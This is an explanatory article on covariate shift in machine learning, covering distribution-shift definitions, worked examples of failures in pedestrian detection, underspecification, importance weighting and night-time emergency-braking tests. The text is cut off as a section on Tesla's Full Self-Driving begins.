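# Covariate shift and the foreseeability of deployment risks in machine learning

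## What is covariate shift?

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that a machine learning system receives while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. A rough example is a driving system that learned to spot pedestrians mostly from pictures in clear daylight and then has to spot them at night or against a low sun. The correct answer for a picture of a person is still "pedestrian". The name comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input variable that varies along with the outcome of interest. Covariate shift matters for safety because a system can pass its tests and then do much worse in use, even though nobody has changed the system or the task.

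Covariate shift is a concept from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples. Each example pairs an input X with a label Y, the correct answer for that input. For a driving system, X might be an image from the front camera and Y either "pedestrian ahead" or "no pedestrian ahead". A model is a function f that predicts the label from the input. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels in the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, to estimate how well the model will perform on inputs it was not trained on.

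That estimate needs a measure of error. A loss function l(f(X), Y) puts a number on how bad a guess is; in the simplest case a right guess costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. The model's risk is its average loss over everything the world might present:

R(f) = E[ l(f(X), Y) ]

Here E stands for the average over the joint distribution P(X, Y), that is, over how often each combination of input and label occurs. Nobody has the whole population of cases, so developers work with the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples they do have:

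R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training makes this average small on the training data, in the hope that the true risk will be small too. The same average over the test data is the error rate that a developer reports.

### The same-distribution assumption

Predicting future performance from a test result requires the further assumption that the training data, the test data and the cases in use all come from the same P(X, Y). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as the default for ordinary learning problems. Its example is a cat detector in a smart cat door, which a company installs in a customer's home and never updates. A large enough test set gives a good estimate of how the door will behave if the assumption holds. Otherwise, the test result is a good estimate of performance on a different population from the one the door encounters.

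Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this assumption the "closed-world assumption" and observe that developers often make it for systems that will work in the open world. Researchers have long known that it commonly fails. Storkey and Sugiyama, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, made this point about supervised learning in general. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), suspected that the problem probably affects every analysis of real-world data. Their reasons range from bias in how people collect data to the impossibility of reproducing the conditions of use at training time. They give the example of a spam filter that took a few years to build, during which the spam changed.

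The usual way of making a test set does not check the assumption. A developer who shuffles one collection of images and sets a fifth of it aside ensures that the training and test data resemble each other, but this does not show whether either resembles what the system will encounter on the road.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

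P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the chance of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) describes which inputs are typical of each label. Any difference in P(X, Y) between training and use is a dataset shift. Covariate shift is the case in which

P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_use(Y|X).

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector is trained on suburban roads, where 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, and deployed in a city centre, where 10% do. Pedestrians look the same in both places, and so do stretches of road without them. An ambiguous dark shape appears in 10% of the frames with a pedestrian and in 1% of the frames without. That shape is a pedestrian about 9% of the time in the suburb and about 53% of the time in the city centre. A model that learned the suburban odds will dismiss too many of these shapes in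 the city.

Concept shift is a change in the correct output for a given input. Suppose a car crosses from a jurisdiction where drivers may turn right at a red light into one where they may not. The image of a red light at an empty junction is the same on both sides of the border, but the correct answer to "may I turn?" is different. Because label shift also changes P(Y|X) wherever an input is ambiguous, as in the dark shape example, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reserves the term "concept shift" for cases in which P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change. It also calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since the change originates outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. Coping with it requires a later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples, to update the model for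 the change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example: if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the stream of pictures would look exactly as before, so the change could not be detected from the inputs alone.

The kind of shift depends on what stays constant, so a change in how common the labels are does not by itself prove label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* distinguishes "pure" covariate shift, in which P(Y) stays the same, from "mixed" covariate shift, in which P(Y) changes because P(X) does. For example, if streets are emptier after dark, more night driving means a smaller share of frames with pedestrians, even though the correct label for each image stays the same.

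*Dive into Deep Learning* offers a causal rule of thumb for choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input X causes the label Y, and label shift is the natural assumption when Y causes X, as diseases cause symptoms. The rule points to label shift for a camera system that detects pedestrians, because the pedestrian causes the image. But the textbook adds that the covariate shift assumption still holds if the input fully determines the label. A clear photograph of a person does this, but an unclear one may not, and then the assumption can fail.

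The terminology varies more than the formulas do. Storkey and Sugiyama, in their abstract, apply "covariate shift" to any difference between the training and test distributions. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) uses "domain shift" as a synonym, and *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that covariate shift is sometimes called "real concept drift".

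### A worked example: day and night

Consider a hypothetical pedestrian detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Of the pedestrians in its test set, 95% appear in daylight. Its overall miss rate on the test is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

The detector then goes into cars that meet half of their pedestrians at night:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.5%.

The overall miss rate is more than five times as high, even though the detector still misses one pedestrian in a hundred by day and one in five at night. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pedestrians met at night adds 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate. That share can differ a good deal from the share of driving hours or recorded frames that occur at night.

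The figure of 1.95% was also correct for mostly daytime conditions. Out of 10,000 test pedestrians, the detector misses 95 of the 9,500 daytime cases and 100 of the 500 nighttime cases, so over half of the misses come from a twentieth of the cases. A developer who sorted the misses by time of day would have seen the problem before any car left the factory. The developer could also have computed the 10.5% by giving each night case ten times its share in the test, a ratio known as its importance weight.

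*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern separately as sub-population shift, in which the data come from the same groups but in new proportions. A mixture Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) becomes Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y), where the α's here are 0.95 and 0.05 and the β's are both 0.5. Such a change counts as covariate shift only if the input reveals the group or all the groups share the same P(Y|X). A new mix of day and night images qualifies because the image shows which it is. A new mix of red-light images from two jurisdictions with different turning rules would not qualify, because the image doesn't show which rule applies. The change in mix would therefore alter the probability that turning is allowed given the image.

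### Is a change of light strictly covariate shift?

Engineers routinely classify changes in lighting as covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies night, sunset, snow and fog the same way, along with sensor faults such as noise and shifted pixels, on the grounds that the content of the scene is the same as in training. This seems right for a moderately darker image, where contrast falls but the pedestrian remains visible and anyone looking at it would give it the same label.

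Glare is harder to classify because it can change P(Y|X) as well as P(X). When sunlight saturates a sensor, the pixels reach their maximum value and the differences between them are lost. Let X be the array of pixels the model receives, and consider a frame that is almost entirely white. In training, such frames might have come from a camera behind a white lorry, with a pedestrian present in one frame out of 1,000. In use, they might come from a low sun over a busy crossing, with a pedestrian present in one out of 20. A pedestrian is then fifty times as likely given the same input, so P(Y|X) has changed and, strictly, this is not covariate shift.

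That verdict depends on what counts as X. If the input also includes the sun's angle, the exposure setting and the car's location, the two kinds of white frame become different inputs, and each may keep its own constant P(Y|X). If X is the scene itself, P(Y|X) is almost trivially constant, since the person is either there or not, but no model receives the scene itself. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, draw a similar distinction in medicine between a predictor's true value and its measured value. The link between the true value and the outcome can carry over to a new setting, but the link between the measured value and the outcome carries over only if one also knows which instrument took the measurement and how its errors behave. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* similarly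 concedes that P(Y|X) may be stable only for some underlying part of the input, while the rest carries incidental correlations that do not survive a change of setting.

Because of this ambiguity, sources classify similar examples differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* lists the slow wear of traffic-camera lenses as concept shift, whereas Hodge and colleagues count blurred camera images as covariate shift. They also count a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit, which seems misplaced under the strict definition. A reading of 30 is below freezing in Fahrenheit but hot in Celsius, so if the label is "ice likely on the road", the correct answer changes even though the input is the same.

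Whether a shift is covariate shift affects whether developers need new labels. If P(Y|X) is constant, their existing labels remain a sound guide to the new conditions, though the data may include too few of the new inputs or have them in the wrong proportions. If P(Y|X) has changed, the old labels can mislead and developers have to collect new ones.

Wan and colleagues would drop the requirement that P(Y|X) stay constant. They count any difference in P(X) between two datasets as covariate shift and allow several kinds of shift to occur at once. Their reason comes from research on sleep measurement. Investigators matched people from the general population to sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic, and prediction still did not perform equally well in the two groups. Doctors refer patients to a sleep clinic for reasons that no dataset fully records, and an unrecorded factor that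 affects both the inputs and the outcome will change the relation between them. The broader definition suits clinical data, where it is rarely safe to assume that the predictors include everything relevant, but calling a change covariate shift then no longer indicates whether the old labels can be trusted. Most of the literature, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, keeps the requirement, and it seems best to read the strict definition as an ideal case that real changes approach to different degrees, with dusk coming close and a saturated sensor falling well short.

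### New mixtures and new inputs

In the day and night example, the training data contained both conditions, and only their proportions changed. If it had contained no night images, nobody could have computed the detector's miss rate when half the images are taken at night, because the 20% miss rate at night would have been unknown.

The support of a distribution is, informally, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it as the set of points around which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. They show that comparing P(Y|X) in training and in use, as covariate shift requires, is not well defined outside the training support. Training data determine P_train(Y|X) only where the training distribution puts some probability. Elsewhere any value is consistent with the data,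 so an average difference between the old and new P(Y|X) over those inputs is arbitrary. Chen and Xia instead match inputs in use with nearby training inputs, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and compare the labels in each pair. This gives a definite answer, but it depends on a prior choice of how to measure the distance between two images.

A training set without snow provides no evidence that P(Y|X) stays the same in heavy snow. An engineer may say it does because a pedestrian in heavy snow is still a pedestrian. That may well be true, but the claim is based on what the word "pedestrian" means.

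For images, deciding where the support ends is a matter of judgement, because almost every camera frame is new at the pixel level. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they are unlike those that the training distribution produces, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that this notion is inherently ambiguous and a poor proxy for danger. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. They also distinguish covariate shift from another kind of novelty, in which an input fits none of the model's categories. If a dog crosses the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs, every answer the model can give is wrong.

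The support of the training data, meaning the range of inputs they cover, does not coincide with the limits that designers write down. These limits form the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work, such as road type, weather and light. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with traffic signs. For a vehicle meant for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in only a handful of training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is present in the data. A vehicle can therefore stay within its design domain and still meet inputs for which its training gave it little or no preparation.

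### What there is to foresee

To ask whether a developer could have foreseen a failure under covariate shift is to ask about at least four different things.

1. That the inputs will change. Night follows day, and a car sold in June will meet winter. This takes no knowledge of the model.
2. Which change will come. A developer may list darkness, rain and fog and leave out a camera mount that slips by a few degrees.
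3. How the model will respond. Nothing about nightfall implies a miss rate of 20%, as opposed to 2% or 60%. That number has to come from night data or from some theory of the model's behaviour.
4. What harm will follow. A missed pedestrian may mean a death, or nothing, depending on the car's speed, on whether a second sensor catches the error and on whether a driver is watching.

A developer can know that a model's inputs will change at deployment without knowing how the model will respond. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The company must have known that real roads look different, but it missed that the engine drew every roadside with the same texture and that the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The detector did very well on rendered test images and disastrously in a real car.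 The textbook also describes a case from its authors' own experience. A start-up wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men, but it lacked healthy volunteers of that age and took its healthy samples from university students. The authors warned the company that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease, and that the sick and healthy men who would take the test would not differ in those ways. They foresaw both the change in inputs and the model's response before there was a product to deploy.

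## Why can a model fail when only its inputs change?

Under covariate shift the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it is not obvious why a model should do worse. A model that had learned the true P(Y|X) for every possible input would have nothing to relearn. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides from Columbia University, gives a short proof. Let p*(y|x) be the true probability of each label given the input and p(y|x) the model's estimate. Let the loss be −log p(y|x), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label that turned out to be correct. For any single input x, the model's average loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by

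E[−log p(Y|x)] − E[−log p*(Y|x)] = KL( p*(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ) ≥ 0.

The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when the two agree. No model does better than the true probabilities at any single x, so none does better on average, however often each x occurs.

Even a perfect model may make more mistakes after a shift. If more frames come from streets so dark that a pedestrian is barely visible, the true probability that one is present will more often be close to 50%, and the error rate will rise. But no other model would do better on those frames. Developers worry about the failures that a different model would have avoided. These are possible because training rewards a model for being right on the training inputs, and mostly on the common ones.

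### Models that are too simple

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that covariate shift does harm in large samples because of misspecification, and that ordinary fitting is already the best choice for a correctly specified model. Ordinary fitting of a misspecified model finds the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be poor for the inputs in use.

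Suppose that y = x² exactly, that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model has to be a straight line y = a + bx. Least squares gives

b = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

a = E[x²] − b · E[x] = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

Over the training range, from 0 to 1, the line y = x − 1/6 is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle, so its error never exceeds 0.17. Testing more points in that range would confirm this. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83 and the true value is 4, an error of 2.17, thirteen times the largest error in the training range.

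A straight line can still approximate the relation at that end. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, and its largest error is again 0.17. The relation between x and y is the same throughout, but the best straight line depends on where the inputs fall.

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) argue in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that simple models are not safer than complicated ones when the inputs change. They trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 participants, in some tests with a different age distribution. Gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, beat a linear model with or without the age shift. Both kinds of model, though, did better when they were trained on a sample from the population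 they were tested on.

### Shortcuts

A flexible model can fit the training data with a rule that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from other distributions. Its best-known example is a network that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass.

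A model that uses only part of X can fail even when P(Y|X) stays constant. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow" is right 95% of the time, both in training and on any test set split off from that collection. In a new collection where half of each species stands on grass, the rule is right 50% of the time. The correct label for each clear photograph is the same in both collections, so P(Y|X) has not changed. But P(Y|g(X)), where g(X) is the background alone, has changed, and the model was using only g(X).

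In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the researchers removed the link between location and shape. At least three rules fit the training images: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to judge by shape, but nothing in the data favours that rule. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used location in this way, although it could presumably still have counted pixels.

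More data of the same kind does not remove shortcuts, because many of them reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass. Some shortcuts are much harder to guess. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which networks relied on fine image patterns that are almost invisible to people, and they report that standard networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A developer who knows that backgrounds will change can test whether a model relies on them, but it is harder to test for reliance on a pattern nobody has noticed.

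Some shortcut failures involve a change in P(Y|X) rather than covariate shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The doctors may have used information that is not in the image, in which case the most accurate model for the training data has to use the ink. In deployment the images have no ink, so an unmarked lesion no longer means that a doctor looked and saw nothing worrying. The probability of cancer given an unmarked image is therefore different, so P(Y|X) has changed. The cow case is different because a model that ignored the grass would have scored at least as well in training, but training did not select it.

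### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues, a large group mostly at Google, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. The straight-line example extends easily to this case. Replace the line with the family

y = x² + c · max(0, x − 1).

Every member fits the training data between 0 and 1 perfectly, whatever the value of c. At x = 2 the prediction is 4 + c. If c starts at a random value, fitting the training data does not change it, so the prediction at x = 2 depends on that random value.

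An epidemic model is a less artificial example. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from those weeks are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data. In the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

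In their main experiments, they looked for the same thing in working systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, using different seeds and starting values. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions artificially degraded at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, which contains pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

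| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also little help in predicting which copies would do well on degraded ones, since the correlations were weak and none was clearly different from zero. The same was true between kinds of degradation, so a copy that handled pixelation well was not reliably better with low contrast.

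The seed accounts for a difference of only a few percentage points between copies, while all 50 copies do worse on pixelated images, by 56 points on average. Anyone who had tested a single copy on such images could therefore have predicted most of the drop. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed understates underspecification, since developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate. That seems right, but the experiment does not measure how much those choices would add.

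The group found similar variation elsewhere:

- Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two copies that were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one.
- For 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, accuracy on British participants had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with accuracy on non-British participants. Underspecification is thus not confined to neural networks.
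- One hundred copies of the language model BERT scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on judging whether two sentences mean similar things. The correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
- Fifteen models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records had nearly equal test scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed laboratory tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread apart.

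The kidney case also suggests a remedy. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. When several models do equally well, a developer can require a further property without losing test accuracy. But the developer has to know which property to require, which in this case meant suspecting that the model was using the hour of a blood test as a cue.

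Recent work has mostly extended these findings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies them to medical imaging. If two runs of the same model can differ significantly, a claim that one model beats another needs more evidence than researchers usually require, and the paper uses simulations to estimate how much more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether a developer can rely on a seed that happened to do well. It studies certified robustness, a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input alters the model's answer. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but for a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation was weak. The study concerns tiny perturbations rather than covariate shift itself, but it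 gives another reason not to assume that a seed chosen on one set of data will do well on another.

### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's paper also contains the standard correction for covariate shift. The aim is to estimate a model's risk in use from training-distribution data. Write the risk in use as a sum over inputs, then multiply and divide by P_train(x):

R_use(f) = Σₓ P_use(x) · E[ l(f(x), Y) | x ]

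= Σₓ P_train(x) · [ P_use(x) / P_train(x) ] · E[ l(f(x), Y) | x ]

= E_train[ w(X) · l(f(X), Y) ], where w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. The derivation assumes that the average loss at each x is the same in training and in use, which follows from a constant P(Y|X). It also assumes that P_train(x) is above zero wherever P_use(x) is, since otherwise the second line divides by zero. With a finite sample, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight and takes the average.

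In the day and night example from the previous section, a daytime pedestrian gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and a nighttime pedestrian gets 0.50/0.05 = 10. The weighted miss rate is

0.95 × 0.53 × 1% + 0.05 × 10 × 20% ≈ 10.5%,

which agrees with the earlier calculation and requires no new labels.

The price is precision. Of 1,000 test images with one pedestrian each, 50 are from the night, and those 50 now carry half of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

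n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / 5,263 ≈ 190.

The 1,000 images thus carry about as much information as 190 images drawn from the new conditions. Even that figure is somewhat too high, because the formula ignores that this detector's results vary more at night. The standard error of the 10.5% estimate is about 2.8 percentage points, the same as a direct test on roughly 120 pedestrians in the new conditions would give.

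The effective sample size falls sharply as the old and new conditions move apart. If only one of the 1,000 images were taken at night, its weight would be 500 and the effective sample size would be 4. The estimated miss rate would then be around 50% or below 1%, depending on whether the detector missed that one pedestrian. With no night images, the weight would be 0.50/0, which is undefined, so no correction would be possible. Dockès and colleagues make the same point about medical data, where weighting can rebalance a dataset with too few women but not one with no women.

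Shimodaira dealt with unstable weights by softening them, replacing w(x) with w(x)^λ for some λ between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. Setting λ = 0 ignores the shift, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. In the day and night example, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size to about 718. But when the weights are rescaled to average one, the estimated miss rate is 4.5%, less than half the true rate. Softening is therefore a dubious way to estimate risk, though it can be a sensible compromise in training, where the aim is a good model rather than an unbiased estimate. Statisticians are still working on how to choose the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) compares Shimodaira's rule with newer ones in simulations where a linear model leaves out cubic and interaction terms, and reports that its own method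 of averaging over several models is competitive.

Weights can also be used in training. In the y = x² example, if the inputs in use are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, training points in that half get a weight of 2 and the others get a weight of 0. The weighted fit is y = 1.5x − 0.54, and its mean squared error on the new inputs is a sixteenth of the old line's, but at x = 0 it is wrong by 0.54. The weighting moves the line's errors to places where no inputs are expected, without making the line a better description of x² overall.

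Developers often compare candidate models using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and tests on it. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites earlier work showing that covariate shift can bias ordinary cross-validation and that importance weights can correct the bias. Without the correction, a developer may choose the model that performs best on the old inputs.

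### Does weighting work for large neural networks?

A straight line has to be wrong somewhere between 0 and 1, and the weights determine where. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors to trade against one another. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs.

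Theory offers an explanation for why the effect of importance weighting fades in the simplest networks. Once a linear classifier separates two classes, further training moves its boundary towards the widest possible gap between them. The position of that gap depends on where the training examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a more general theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication project, reached conclusions consistent with Byrd and Lipton's.

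Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the weights' effect with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They were not satisfied with this fix because the weights' influence then depends on the size of a penalty unrelated to the shift. Their experiments weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift. The argument about separable data should also apply to weights on inputs, but they did not test that case.

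Even flexible models can need weights. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that most of the theory suggesting otherwise assumes that the model class contains the true relation. A flexible class may not contain it, for example if the class consists of smooth functions and the true relation has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, a method that covers models from straight lines to very flexible curves. With more data, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in the class, and when the true relation lies outside the class, which approximation is best depends on the weights. Shimodaira's result thus extends to flexible models, although extra flexibility usually makes the remaining gap smaller.

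In the UK Biobank experiment, weighting helped the linear model on the shifted age groups but made gradient boosting worse. Dockès and colleagues explain that the flexible model already fitted both young and old participants reasonably well, so the weights only added noise. Weighting during training is most likely to help a large network when something such as early stopping or strong regularization keeps it from fitting every example, and when the new conditions are present in the training data but rare. Weighting does little about underspecification. All the curves y = x² + c · max(0, x − 1) have zero error on the training data, so they still have zero error however the examples are weighted.

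None of these difficulties affects the weighting of test results. The 10.5% estimate is as valid for a network with a billion parameters as for a straight line, provided the test set includes night images and P(Y|X) does not change.

### Data from the new conditions

In the day and night example, the weights were easy to compute because the shares of day and night were given. In practice, developers have to estimate P_use(x)/P_train(x) from data. *JAWS* (2022) uses a common method, which is to train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives odds of ten to one that an image like this one comes from the new set, its weight is 10. This avoids the expense of labeling the new inputs, but developers still need the inputs themselves. The method fails if the classifier can distinguish every training image from every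 new one, because the two sets then do not overlap and the training data contain no examples of the new kind to reweight.

Other remedies have a similar requirement. Test-time adaptation, which *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) applies to the problem of equally good models, adjusts a model using the inputs it receives in use, so it cannot begin until those inputs arrive. A developer can act earlier by testing on deliberately altered images, as D'Amour and colleagues did, but then has to choose the alterations. That choice matters because performance on one kind of degradation correlated only weakly with performance on another in their tests. A network selected for its performance on blurred images may be no better than the others when the contrast drops.

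## What happens to deployed vision systems when the light changes?

D'Amour and colleagues took their degraded photographs from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It contains ImageNet photographs degraded in 15 ways, including fog, frost and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five intensities. Each photograph keeps its label, so the test comes close to strict covariate shift, at least while the object remains recognizable.

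In their results, altered contrast did far more damage than altered brightness, and the way ImageNet-C makes the two changes suggests why. The brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so the differences between neighbouring pixels survive, except where a pixel reaches its maximum value. The contrast change pulls each pixel value x towards the image's average m:

x′ = m + c · (x − m)

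At the highest intensity, c is 0.05, so two pixels 100 levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale end up 5 levels apart. BiT's greater size and extra training data considerably reduced the loss from the contrast change, but hardly reduced the loss from the brightness change.

### Fog and night in street scenes

ImageNet-C imitates fog with a cloudy pattern over the whole photograph, however far away the objects are. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A standard formula gives the brightness that reaches a camera from an object at distance d:

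I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is the fog's density. If visibility is 150 metres, which by convention means that 5% of an object's contrast remains at that distance, β is about 0.02 per metre. A pedestrian 50 metres away then keeps 37% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A car at 110 km/h covers 50 metres in about 1.6 seconds, so even a modest loss of detection range leaves much less time to brake.

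*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 images of real street scenes, divided about equally among fog, night, rain and snow. It pairs each one with an image of the same place in clear conditions. The task is to assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. Networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in daylight and fair weather, did worst on the night images. Networks trained on labelled images from the adverse conditions did much better, although night remained the hardest.

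That improvement suggests that much of the original loss came from the training data. The night images contained information that the daylight networks had not learned to use. But some information was missing from the images. The labellers marked regions they could not identify with certainty from the adverse image alone, and they consulted the clear view of the same place to work out what was there.

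### Night tests of emergency braking

Tests of finished cars come closer to measuring the risk on the road. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring organization, tested four cars whose systems could detect pedestrians. In 40% of daylight runs at 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road. AAA found the systems ineffective at night.

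Crash records show a similar pattern. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compares pedestrian crash rates for vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians. Cicchino, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that the rate was 27% lower overall for vehicles with the system, but she found no difference on dark roads without street lighting.

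Later in 2022 the IIHS published its first ratings from a night test on a dark track. Only four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half received the lowest rating or no credit. By then manufacturers could easily have foreseen that their vehicles would encounter pedestrians at night, and the spread of ratings shows that better performance was feasible with existing technology.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a less predictable result from a more recent IIHS experiment. Researchers drove three 2023 models towards a crossing dummy at 25 mph at night, and varied the road lighting and the dummy's clothes. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective clothing made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to slow down. A developer who reasoned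 from human eyesight would have predicted the opposite, because reflective clothing makes a pedestrian easier for a human driver to notice.

These tests measure the whole car, so they cannot isolate covariate shift. A collision may result from weak headlights, a noisy sensor, too few night images in the training data or a setting that delays braking until the system is nearly certain. The comparison also complicates the argument about sensors in the Tesla case below. The Subaru uses two cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda each combine one camera with radar. The three cars differ in many other ways, so the results are not evidence against radar, but they do show that adding it is not enough.

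### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

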